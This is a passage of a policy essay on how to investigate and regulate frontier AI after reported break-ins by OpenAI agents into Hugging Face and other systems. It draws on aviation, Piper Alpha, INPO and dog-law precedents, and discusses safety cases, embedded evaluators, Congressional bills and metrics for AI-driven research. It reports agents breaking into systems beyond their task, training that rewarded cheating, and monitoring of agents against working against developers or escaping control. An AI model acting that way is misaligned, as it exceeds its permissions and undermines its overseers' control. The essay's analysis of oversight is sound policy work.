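Developers would object that an investigator might expose trade secrets. OpenAI removed details of how the main model was trained and used, and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 passages. The reviewers saw much more than they could publish, so secrecy mainly limited what their readers could learn. American law already lets the NTSB receive trade secrets and restricts their publication, though the board can release them to protect public safety after notifying the company. An AI board could work the same way. Importantly, the board would then decide what to leave out, instead of the company under investigation.

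A stronger objection is that someone might steal a preserved model. OpenAI encrypted its main model after the attack and barred even its own researchers from using it. That was prudent, but it meant nobody could rerun the model to test an explanation. Investigators could instead rerun a preserved model on an isolated machine with the developer's help, and skip the experiment if they could not make it safe.

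Another question is when the police should take over. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there had been no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In American aviation, the NTSB hands the lead to the FBI if the attorney general, after consulting the board's chair, decides a crash was probably an intentional crime. A similar rule for AI would let safety investigators start work before the attacker was identified.

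Few people outside the largest developers have the expertise for this work. Giving developers party status would help, as it does in aviation, and engineers from rival companies might spot problems that a developer's own staff had missed. But rivals would learn commercial secrets, so the board might have to limit them to particular questions. The board would still need permanent staff who did not expect to ask the same companies for access or a job the following year.

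Investigators can learn which conditions make a failure more likely without completely explaining a model's inner workings. A failure in a learned system probably has no single cause, as some people argue, but the same is true of many plane crashes. One NTSB member attributed the Washington collision to "systemic issues across multiple organizations", and the board still made 50 specific recommendations.

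Experiments can reveal some of those conditions. After the attack, OpenAI measured how readily a model broke into systems outside its task, and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls. Outsiders would need access to the model to confirm the company's result. The result also does not explain why the model behaved that way without those controls. This gap is serious for a system that helps to build its successors, because a successor may inherit the tendency without the instructions that kept it in check.

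## Choosing the form of oversight

After investigators explain a failure, legislators have to choose a kind of rule to prevent the next one, and the explanation narrows their options. If a machine lacked a valve, the law can require one. If a competent tester would have found the product dangerous, officials can require testing before sale, as American drug law does. A company that ran a hazardous operation carelessly may stay careless after installing a new valve, so the law has to change how the company manages danger. Managers who left others to bear a risk may behave better if they have to pay for the damage. If another company had already made the same mistake, the industry needs a way to share warnings.

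Each of these remedies corresponds to a form of oversight, and each asks something different of the regulator.

| Form of oversight | What the regulator has to know | How it copes with change | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed technical standards: the law states the design or the limit | The right answer, in advance | Badly, because someone has to rewrite the standard | Companies follow the text while the danger moves elsewhere |
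| Prior approval: nobody may sell or use the product until officials agree | How to test the product, and which results are good enough | Slowly, because each new version needs a decision | The tests miss what happens in real use, or officials depend on the applicant's data |
| Safety cases: the company argues, with evidence, that its activity is acceptably safe | Enough to find the holes in the argument | Well, if the company has to revise its case when the system changes | The case becomes paperwork that defends a decision the company has already made |
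| Liability and insurance: the company pays for the harm it causes | Little in advance, though courts have to establish cause and fault afterwards | Well, because the duty applies to any product | The damage exceeds what the company can pay, or victims cannot prove the cause |
| Industry peer review: companies inspect each other | Enough to notice when reviewers are too lenient | Well, because reviewers use the same technology | Reviewers protect the industry, or keep bad findings secret |

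Prior approval and safety cases may both require an official's consent before work starts. Under prior approval, officials work out what could go wrong and choose the tests, whereas a safety case requires the company to identify the dangers and explain why its precautions are sufficient. A safety case suits a technology the company understands better than the government does, but it also lets the company decide which dangers to write about.

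Liability requires the least foresight from officials, but it is weakest for the largest accidents. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1 percent risk of an accident costing $2 trillion. The expected damage is $20 billion, but the owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is only $500 million. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, and insurers might inspect the companies they cover. But insurers usually set prices from past losses, and nobody has a useful record of losses from AI catastrophes.

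Legislators can combine these forms. The proposals Amodei published on 30 November would keep companies liable for harm even if they had met every new safety requirement, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Without that provision, a company could use its compliance with a weak rule as a defence in court.

### Piper Alpha and the safety case

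On the evening of 6 July 1988, a pump failed on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. The night shift started a second pump that the day shift had taken out of service. They did not know that contractors had removed its safety valve for maintenance and fitted a metal plate over the opening. The pump and the valve had separate permits, and the night shift knew only about the pump's. Flammable liquid leaked past the plate, turned to gas and exploded at about 10 p.m.

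Several other weaknesses made the accident much worse. The walls around the equipment could resist fire but not an explosion. Staff had set the firefighting pumps to manual to protect divers in the water, and nobody could reach the controls. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the shared pipeline, and about 20 minutes after the explosion a gas pipeline from one of them burst. Most of the crew gathered in the accommodation block to wait for helicopters, which could not land in the smoke. Of the 226 people on board, 165 died, as did two rescuers. Many of the 61 survivors had climbed down or jumped into the sea.

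Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in November 1990. He found that Occidental, the operator, had not prepared for a major emergency and that its staff routinely departed from the written permit procedure. He also criticised the Department of Energy. One of its inspectors had visited the platform shortly before the disaster and found little wrong. Inspectors mostly checked equipment against detailed regulations, and Cullen thought their visits too superficial to show how well the company managed safety.

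The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations. In April 1991 it moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the general regulator of workplace safety. Regulations made in 1992 then required a safety case for every installation. The operator had to identify what could cause a major accident, explain how it had reduced the risks, and show that the crew could shelter and escape. Existing platforms had to stop operating if HSE had not accepted their safety cases by November 1995. Before the disaster, Occidental could answer an inspector by pointing to each rule it had met, but a safety case would have required it to explain why a leak next to the control room would not destroy the platform.

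A version of Cullen's remedy was already in use on land, where large chemical plants had been writing similar reports since the mid-1980s, after accidents at Flixborough in England and Seveso in Italy. As with the drug laws, a disaster led to wider use of an idea that specialists had already worked out.

British waters have had no platform disaster on that scale since. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because such disasters were rare before the reform too. If the old system would have produced one every 25 years on average (an invented rate), the chance of going 35 years without one would still be about one in four.

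Smaller failures provide more data. HSE counted 61 serious leaks of oil and gas in 2008–09, the lowest number since it took over, but 85 the following year. Between 2004 and 2007 it inspected nearly 100 installations and found safety-critical equipment poorly maintained on many of them. All the installations should have had an accepted safety case, so a safety case did not guarantee that the equipment worked.

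Other changes could explain the improvement. Operators started moving valves and improving escape routes before Cullen reported, work that their trade association estimated cost about £1 billion. In 1989 the government required emergency shut-off valves on pipelines to platforms, a fixed technical standard that probably prevented some of the worst outcomes. Newer platforms had safer layouts, and accident rates fell in many British industries that did not use safety cases. The safety case probably helped, but nobody can separate its effect from those of the valves and newer designs.

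Safety cases can also fail badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. A safety case that contractors had recently completed for the Nimrod should have identified the danger of fuel leaking near a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, found that the contractors had left about 40 percent of the hazards unresolved. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, and treated the document as a formality. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it assumed a successor was safe because earlier generations had caused no trouble.

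### Three Mile Island and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. A control room light suggested the valve had closed, but it showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and reduced the emergency supply. About half the core melted. The containment building held, little radiation escaped, and nobody died.

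The same kind of valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, and the operators there had misread the situation in the same way. The reactor was running at low power, so the mistake did little damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, urged colleagues to warn other plants, but the company had not warned them before the accident.

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. In its report, published in October 1979, the commission blamed people and organisations more than equipment. Operators had poor training and confusing instructions. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had concentrated so much on large equipment failures that it neglected the small faults and human errors that caused the accident. Kemeny's commission concluded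 that more regulations would not be enough, and that the industry had to set and police higher standards of its own.

Electricity companies had already started planning such a body, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) opened in Atlanta in December 1979. Every company that ran an American nuclear plant joined. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff on loan from other companies. The team watches people work for about two weeks, then grades the plant. INPO does not publish the grades, but chief executives learn them at a private meeting, where a poor grade embarrasses them in front of people whose opinion they value. A bad grade can also raise a plant's insurance premium.

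*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, explains that companies accepted this because an accident at one badly run plant could turn the public against all of them. A well-run company therefore had a financial reason to care about maintenance at other companies' plants. Most electricity companies were also local monopolies at the time, so they lost no customers by helping a company in another state run its reactor better.

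Shared interest was not always enough to make a plant's owner act on its peer reviewers' criticism. INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years, but the owner acted only after a government agency closed the plant. The NRC ordered the closure in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a severe letter to the owner's board, and the company's most senior executives left.

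The industry's performance improved greatly. By INPO's figures, a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and none by the late 2000s. American plants produced about 56 percent of their maximum output in 1980 and around 90 percent in the early 2000s.

Other changes besides INPO contributed to the improvement at American reactors. The NRC ordered many changes to training and control rooms after the accident. In the 1990s some states opened their electricity markets to competition, so owners earned more by keeping reactors running, and experienced operators bought plants from weaker ones. Several poorly performing plants closed, which raised the average without improving the remaining plants. Every American operator had joined INPO, so researchers have no group of non-members for comparison.

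Fewer shutdowns also don't prove that a catastrophe has become less likely. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck in 1977, found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid. Only a thin steel lining held back the pressurised water. The plant had been running well by the usual measures, and neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors had stopped the corrosion in time.

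### A rule for the last dog

Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 is an example of a rule written mainly to prevent a repeat of the last accident. In May 1991 pit bull terriers badly injured a man in Lincoln and a six-year-old girl in Bradford. Within days Kenneth Baker, the minister responsible, promised a ban. The House of Commons passed the bill in a single day, and most of the Act was in force by 12 August. It banned four types of fighting dog, including the pit bull, unless the owner obtained an exemption. It also made it an offence to let any dog be dangerously out of control in a public place.

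The ban depends on what a dog looks like. The British Kennel Club did not recognise pit bulls as a breed, so police and courts have to measure the animal and compare it with a description, and the owner has to prove that it is not of a banned type. In a 2008 case, the High Court called the Act "a notoriously ill-conceived statute" (*Is it time to reform the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991*, 2025). Parliament had to amend it in 1997 to give courts more freedom to spare a dog, and again in 2014 to cover attacks on private property.

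Meanwhile, breeders produced the XL bully, a large dog descended partly from pit bulls. The government did not ban it until the end of 2023, after several people had died. The Act had named types of dog that existed in 1991, and their descendants could be just as dangerous without matching the description. A law that named particular AI models, or one way of building them, would have the same problem with later systems.

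The comparative research explains why governments pass such laws. Lodge and Hood's *Pavlovian policy responses to media feeding frenzies* (2002) examined dangerous-dog policy in several western European countries. It found that under certain political conditions, a single bite could leave ministers with a "forced choice", in which they could no longer do nothing. Public anger can force ministers to act, but they still have a good deal of choice over what the law says. A closer comparison of Britain and Germany showed that institutions also influenced what each government did. In Germany, the states are responsible for public order, so they wrote their own lists of dangerous breeds after two dogs killed a boy in Hamburg in 2000.

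Enforcement was also weak. *Responses to the issue of status dogs* (Harding, 2022) notes that Lodge and Hood found it "patchy" after a short period of vigour. *Barking Up the Wrong Tree* (Schiavone) cites growing evidence that breed bans do not reduce bites and that other factors predict aggression better than breed.

Faunalytics' *‘Dangerous’ Dogs* lists reasons for keeping the Act's ban, including the strength of the banned types and the lack of a feasible substitute. A ban on unusually strong dogs might also prevent deaths without reducing the number of bites, so a count of bites can't settle whether to keep it. Even so, the general offence of letting a dog get out of control has needed less revision than the list of types, because it applies to any dog bred later.

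### Three tests for a draft rule

Legislators could avoid a repeat by asking three questions before they vote:

1. Would the rule have covered this failure?
2. Would it cover three likely variants of it?
3. Can the regulator check whether companies comply?

The pit bull ban covered the dog in Bradford, but it would not have covered an attack by another breed, by a new cross that did not fit the description, or by a legal dog in its owner's home. Police also struggled to tell whether a dog was of a banned type.

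Suppose a legislature is considering two bills after the attack on Hugging Face. The first bans a training method in which a developer rewards a model based solely on an automated grader's output. OpenAI had found that its training sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, so the ban is plausibly connected to the failure. The second bill requires a developer to submit a safety case for every successor before testing it, using it or letting it help build the next one.

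| Test | Ban on one training method | Duty to justify each successor |
|---|---|---|
| The attack on Hugging Face | Only if this kind of training caused the behaviour, which nobody outside OpenAI has checked | Covered, because the duty starts before testing |
| Variant: an agent breaks in during ordinary work, as in the Medicare breach | Only if the developer had used the banned method | Covered |
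| Variant: a different training method produces the same behaviour | Not covered | Covered |
| Variant: a successor picks up the behaviour from a model that helped to train it | Probably not covered | Covered, if the case has to include the models that helped |
| Can the regulator check? | Fairly easily, from training records, if the law defines the method well | Only with experts, access to the evidence and enough time |

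The duty to justify each successor does much better on the first two tests, but a rule can cover a failure without preventing it. If OpenAI had written a safety case in early July, it might have claimed that the test environment was sealed, since it appears to have believed this. A good reviewer would have asked about recent alarms and learned about the software store that agents had just brought down. The law should therefore require developers to include evidence against their own conclusion, such as recent near misses. When the duty begins also matters, because a duty that began only at release would have missed the unreleased model that did most of the damage.

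The duty's main weakness is that compliance is hard to check. In *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) separate laws, standards, assessment procedures, measuring tools and certification, and point out that a law may require an assessment without saying how to do it. Two inspectors could then read the same safety case and reach opposite conclusions.

An outside review of Anthropic's work shows that a developer's safety arguments can be checked and that current arguments may fall short. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk through automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model, and METR objected to its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR could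 publish this criticism but had no power to reject the report. A regulator with that power would have had to decide whether to stop the work because the argument was poor, even though nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

A legislature could reduce the problem by adding a few fixed standards that are easy to inspect. In the autumn, OpenAI itself recommended two practices that could become such standards: storing records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them, and training frontier models without live internet access. An inspector can verify both without understanding a model's reasoning. Such rules will go out of date, but the broader duty would still apply. Britain adopted a similar combination after Piper Alpha, requiring both shut-off valves and safety cases.

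### AI safety cases and who marks them

Researchers proposed AI safety cases well before the break-ins. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan connect the debate to older safety-critical industries, where the argument in a safety case has to be defensible and apply to a particular context. Context matters for AI because a model that is safe when it answers questions may be unsafe when it can run programs.

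OpenAI has taken some steps towards this. On 29 September it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and warned that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines did not cover the use of finished models, inside or outside the company. By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

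These reviews address the right stages, since they start before release. But OpenAI's own staff write the safety case and review it, although a company advisory group may examine the decision and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. Critics who say that AI companies are writing their own examinations have a good point, but the main problem is that the company also decides whether its case is good enough. Oil companies write their own safety cases too, but HSE decides whether to accept them, so an oil company that is behind schedule cannot lower the standard.

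On 30 November or shortly afterwards, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that all developers be required to prove their safeguards adequate before crossing set levels of capability. This resembles a duty to justify each successor, at least at those levels. OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the requirement and what part governments would play. Its preferred measure of capability also relies on figures from its internal code, which outsiders cannot verify, so the proposal does poorly on the third test.

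### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside a company can look for evidence that the company did not think to provide. In October, six METR employees began working inside Anthropic with company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings, though it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR may publicly disagree with a removal. Customer data, legal advice and the design of the models are off limits.

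According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't remove an examiner for writing a report it dislikes, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November, with METR and three other research organisations: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's assignment resembles part of a safety case. Over four months, its team will examine four claims, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out:

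- Training did not encourage models to work against their developers.
- Strong tests do not provoke them into doing so.
- Models have not tried it while employees were using them.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

These claims are useful because evidence could prove each of them wrong. But the value of the exercise depends on what Apollo can see. OpenAI approves which staff Apollo's assessors may talk to, and if anyone else contacts them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal.

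Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that this falls well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, objected that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It is fair to treat the programme as a trial, but restricting whom assessors can talk to could hide what they need to hear. Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face reached staff on call, who might not have been on an approved list.

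Employees also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but a worried engineer might now say less. A law protecting communication with registered evaluators would help.

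Payment can also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture to evaluate it, and the two also run a joint business, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide). A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties. A regulator could collect a fee from every developer and choose the evaluator itself, so that the evaluator would not lose its next contract for writing a harsh report.

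Tests would still have limits even with better access and funding. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that test results often provide little information about how a model behaves outside the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). This is a problem for any form of oversight, but especially for prior approval, which relies on tests to predict how a model will behave after it is approved.

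### An AI version of INPO?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (2026) reports that it would support outside testing, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. Supporters say the government's own testing centre lacks the expertise and money to examine frontier models properly. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) adds that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had earlier proposed a government-backed body similar to the one through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

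One AI developer's failure can, to some extent, hurt the others. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, led to demands for laws that would bind OpenAI's competitors too. But the nuclear industry had three advantages that SAFA would lack. First, INPO included every operator. Meta's chief executive opposes industry-wide coordination, and Li reports that Meta and many developers of freely downloadable models would probably be outside the first round of assessments. Second, electricity companies could share what they knew without losing customers, while AI developers compete for the same ones. Third, and most importantly, the NRC could close a plant that ignored its peers, whereas a SAFA member could leave if SAFA found its successor system unsafe.

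A standards body of this kind could still help spread lessons quickly, which is what INPO did best, but it would be a poor substitute for a regulator that can refuse permission.

### The proposals before Congress

The American AI Security Act, a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would introduce prior approval. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before releasing them, or before deploying them after substantial changes. The agency would have 30 days to examine whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk reports that a developer could go ahead if the government missed the deadline. Congress removed a similar default from drug law in 1962. The bill also requires review only for release or deployment, so it would probably not have covered OpenAI's unreleased research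 model while the company was only testing it.

Anthropic circulated a draft bill that relies more on auditors. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Even then, the department would have to persuade a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that developers could pay their auditors directly as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

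Anthropic's draft bill puts most of the burden of proof on the government, which would have to show that a model was dangerous, whereas a safety case requires the developer to show that it is safe. Officials would need strong evidence about a model that its developer knows much better than they do, and they could rarely produce it for a fault that nobody yet understands. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted and that parts of it could be improved. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* includes his statement and objects that a company circulating a bill is showing legislators what it would accept.

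Amodei's November proposals are considerably stronger than the Gottheimer bill. Evaluators would work inside each company, and regulators could block training if a model's capabilities had passed set limits without matching progress on safety. The proposals would also cover an unreleased successor, which the bill might miss. So far they are only an outline, while the bill is already drafted in legislative language.

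Some legislators think no form of examination is good enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Under a ban, officials would not have to judge whether a superintelligent system was safe, but they would still have to decide whether a particular successor was powerful enough to be banned. That would require much the same tests, access and expert staff as the other proposals.

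## Setting limits for AI that builds its successors

A legislature could limit self-improvement without banning superintelligence, but only if officials can tell when a developer has reached the limit. They could measure at least five things.

### What a rule could measure

| Measure | What it shows | Who holds the data | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research led by AI | How much of the work people only supervise | The developer, in its code, work records and internal messages | Choose a way of counting tasks that gives a low share |
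| Speed-up attributable to AI | How much faster research goes than it would without AI | The developer, from surveys, trials and the progress of its models | Compare with a period when research was already fast |
| Generation time | How often a successor takes over | The developer, since outsiders see only released models | Call a successor an update |
| Computing used without a human decision | How much AI can do before anyone has a chance to refuse | The developer, and any cloud company it rents from | Have one person approve thousands of jobs at once |
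| Control over the approval test | Whether people can still keep a successor out of use | The developer, in its access records and past decisions | Have staff sign results that they haven't read |

The share of research led by AI depends on how the developer counts. Suppose AI leads 90 one-hour tasks and people lead 10 nine-hour tasks. AI then leads 90 percent of the tasks, but those tasks take up only half of the total hours. A law limiting this share would have to specify which figure to use.

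Even an accurate share would not measure how much faster the research goes. Suppose coding takes 40 of every 100 hours of research and AI makes it ten times faster. The research then takes 64 hours, which is about 1.6 times faster. Even if AI did the coding instantly, the other 60 hours would remain, and the speed-up would be less than 1.7. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic ran into this limit when Claude wrote more of the code and human review became the constraint. A developer in this position can speed up research by reviewing less, so a law that limits speed must also protect human review.

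Measuring the speed-up requires an estimate of how long the same progress would have taken without AI. Asking staff is easy but unreliable. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly decided whether 16 experienced programmers could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge how much they help. METR (2026) cited such misjudgements as one reason to discount the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

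Public tests of AI models can't replace this evidence. In CORE-Bench, for example, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Anthropic reports that models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score fifteen months later. That shows AI can do one part of a researcher's job, but not how much time it saves inside a company.

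Progress will keep accelerating only if each new model speeds up research by more than the next improvement gets harder, so a twofold speed-up alone doesn't prove that it will. Suppose a new model makes research twice as fast. If the next improvement takes three times as much work as the last, it will take 1.5 times as long, but if it takes only 1.5 times as much work, it will arrive in three-quarters of the time. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* how such a loop could start, but note that limited computing power could weaken it. Officials should therefore also track the time between model generations, because a self-sustaining speed-up should eventually shorten it.

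A generation is hard to define in law because developers often change a model after its first training, and a large enough change may amount to a successor. The FRONTIER Act, the oversight bill before Congress, gives officials 180 days to write criteria for a "substantial modification" of a model. A rule on generation time could use the same criteria, so that a developer could not avoid the rule by labeling a successor as a minor update, such as version 5.1.

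Any measure of the computing an AI agent uses without a human decision must define what counts as a decision. If an engineer gives an agent a budget of a million processor-hours and comes back a week later, a person has approved all of the computing but none of the experiments. Recording how much computing an agent can use before it has to ask for approval again would be more informative. A cloud company could confirm the total amount used but would not usually know who had approved what.

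Control over the approval test is easier to check because it is partly a matter of fact. An inspector can ask who may edit the test, who may refuse a successor, and when someone last did. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies record what their AI systems have permission to do and how often they use AI in high-stakes decisions. Both records are fairly easy to start keeping. Reviewing approved work and counting the errors people missed takes more effort, but it is the best way to find out whether the approvals are an effective check.

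### The figures for 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In September 2026 it introduced an index that applies Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale to its own research. In August, Claude "led" 26 percent of the work (level 4, where people only supervise), up from less than 1 percent in February, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, which leaves roughly two-thirds at level 3, where Claude works under close human direction. Anthropic said Claude was not fully autonomous in any area the index measured.

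Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. An outsider would want to know whether the same model rated both months, since a more generous rater could raise the index even if nothing else had changed. The rise from 1 to 26 percent may also look more sudden than it was. If Claude was almost good enough to lead many tasks in February, a small improvement could have moved them all up a level. The index is a useful warning, but a poor basis for a legal limit until someone outside Anthropic has repeated the ratings.

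In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the research was twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In November it said that the company, judged partly on forecasts, had met its twofold threshold but that its newest released model had not. If a law had set its limit at a twofold speed-up, lawyers could have argued either that Anthropic had crossed it or that it had not. Such a law would have to say whether the limit applies to a model or a company, and whether forecasts count.

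The index comes with figures on human supervision. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and passed about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people. This may be a sensible use of people's time, since nobody could read everything that 30,000 agents do. But the automated systems decide what people see, and a fault that both systems missed would probably not reach a person this way.

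In a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the computing Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. The share was about 12 percent for research that AI carried out. Anthropic warns that these figures are an imperfect guide to how much it cares about safety, because safety research can take a lot of people's time without much computing.

Other companies have published less that outsiders can compare. OpenAI claimed in September to have an automated research intern, but nobody can convert that milestone into a share of research or a speed-up. Chan and colleagues report that AI generates half of the new code at Google, but the share of code is weak evidence of the speed of research. Anthropic has urged other leading developers to publish similar measurements, according to Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research*. But officials still could not compare the results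 if each company designed its own index.

### What the companies have promised

The largest developers have already set their own limits on self-improvement, in documents that explain how they manage severe risks.

| Company | Threshold | What the company says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (framework of April 2025), "High" | A model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Strengthen security |
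| OpenAI (same framework), "Critical" | AI research is fully automated, for example because a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind (framework of September 2025) | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, or can replace any Google team that works on improving AI at a similar cost | Strengthen security, and review a safety case before release and, for the most advanced research abilities, before large-scale internal use |
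| Anthropic (policy in force in November 2026) | AI assistance doubles the pace of AI progress | Set out the risks and its safeguards in published risk reports |

OpenAI makes the firmest promise, but it applies only once research is moving about five times faster, so that a year's work takes about ten weeks. Anthropic sets a far lower threshold, but its main response when that threshold is reached is to explain itself.

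The thresholds also use different baselines. OpenAI compares progress with 2024, and Google DeepMind compares it with historical rates. A fixed baseline matters because a moving one can hide an acceleration. If research doubled in speed in 2026 and stayed at that speed, a comparison in 2027 would show a twofold speed-up over 2024 but none over the previous year.

Each company can rewrite its own framework, so it can drop any of these limits when it chooses. A law could start with the companies' thresholds, set a common baseline, and give an official the power to decide when a company has reached a threshold.

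### What Congress is considering

The FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July, would regulate some of the work inside companies without naming self-improvement. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that increase with a developer's size:

- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years would have to publish a safety framework that covers decisions about internal use. It would have an outside audit every year and report catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally.
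- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier, who could see unredacted records at any time.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or internal use of a model only if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines such a risk as the possibility of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. Doubling the speed of research would not meet that definition by itself, because officials would still have to show how the faster research could lead to harm on that scale.

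Trahan's revised version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to Politico, as cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup describes recursive self-improvement as AI systems helping to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

The final wording will need to define "little human involvement" more exactly. If it means level 5 on Epoch AI's scale, the duties would not yet apply to Anthropic, which reports no work at that level. If it includes level 4, they would apply to about a quarter of the company's research. A developer could also stay below level 5 indefinitely by keeping a person in the process who approves everything. A better law would require disclosure well before full automation and have auditors check whether the human approvals are real.

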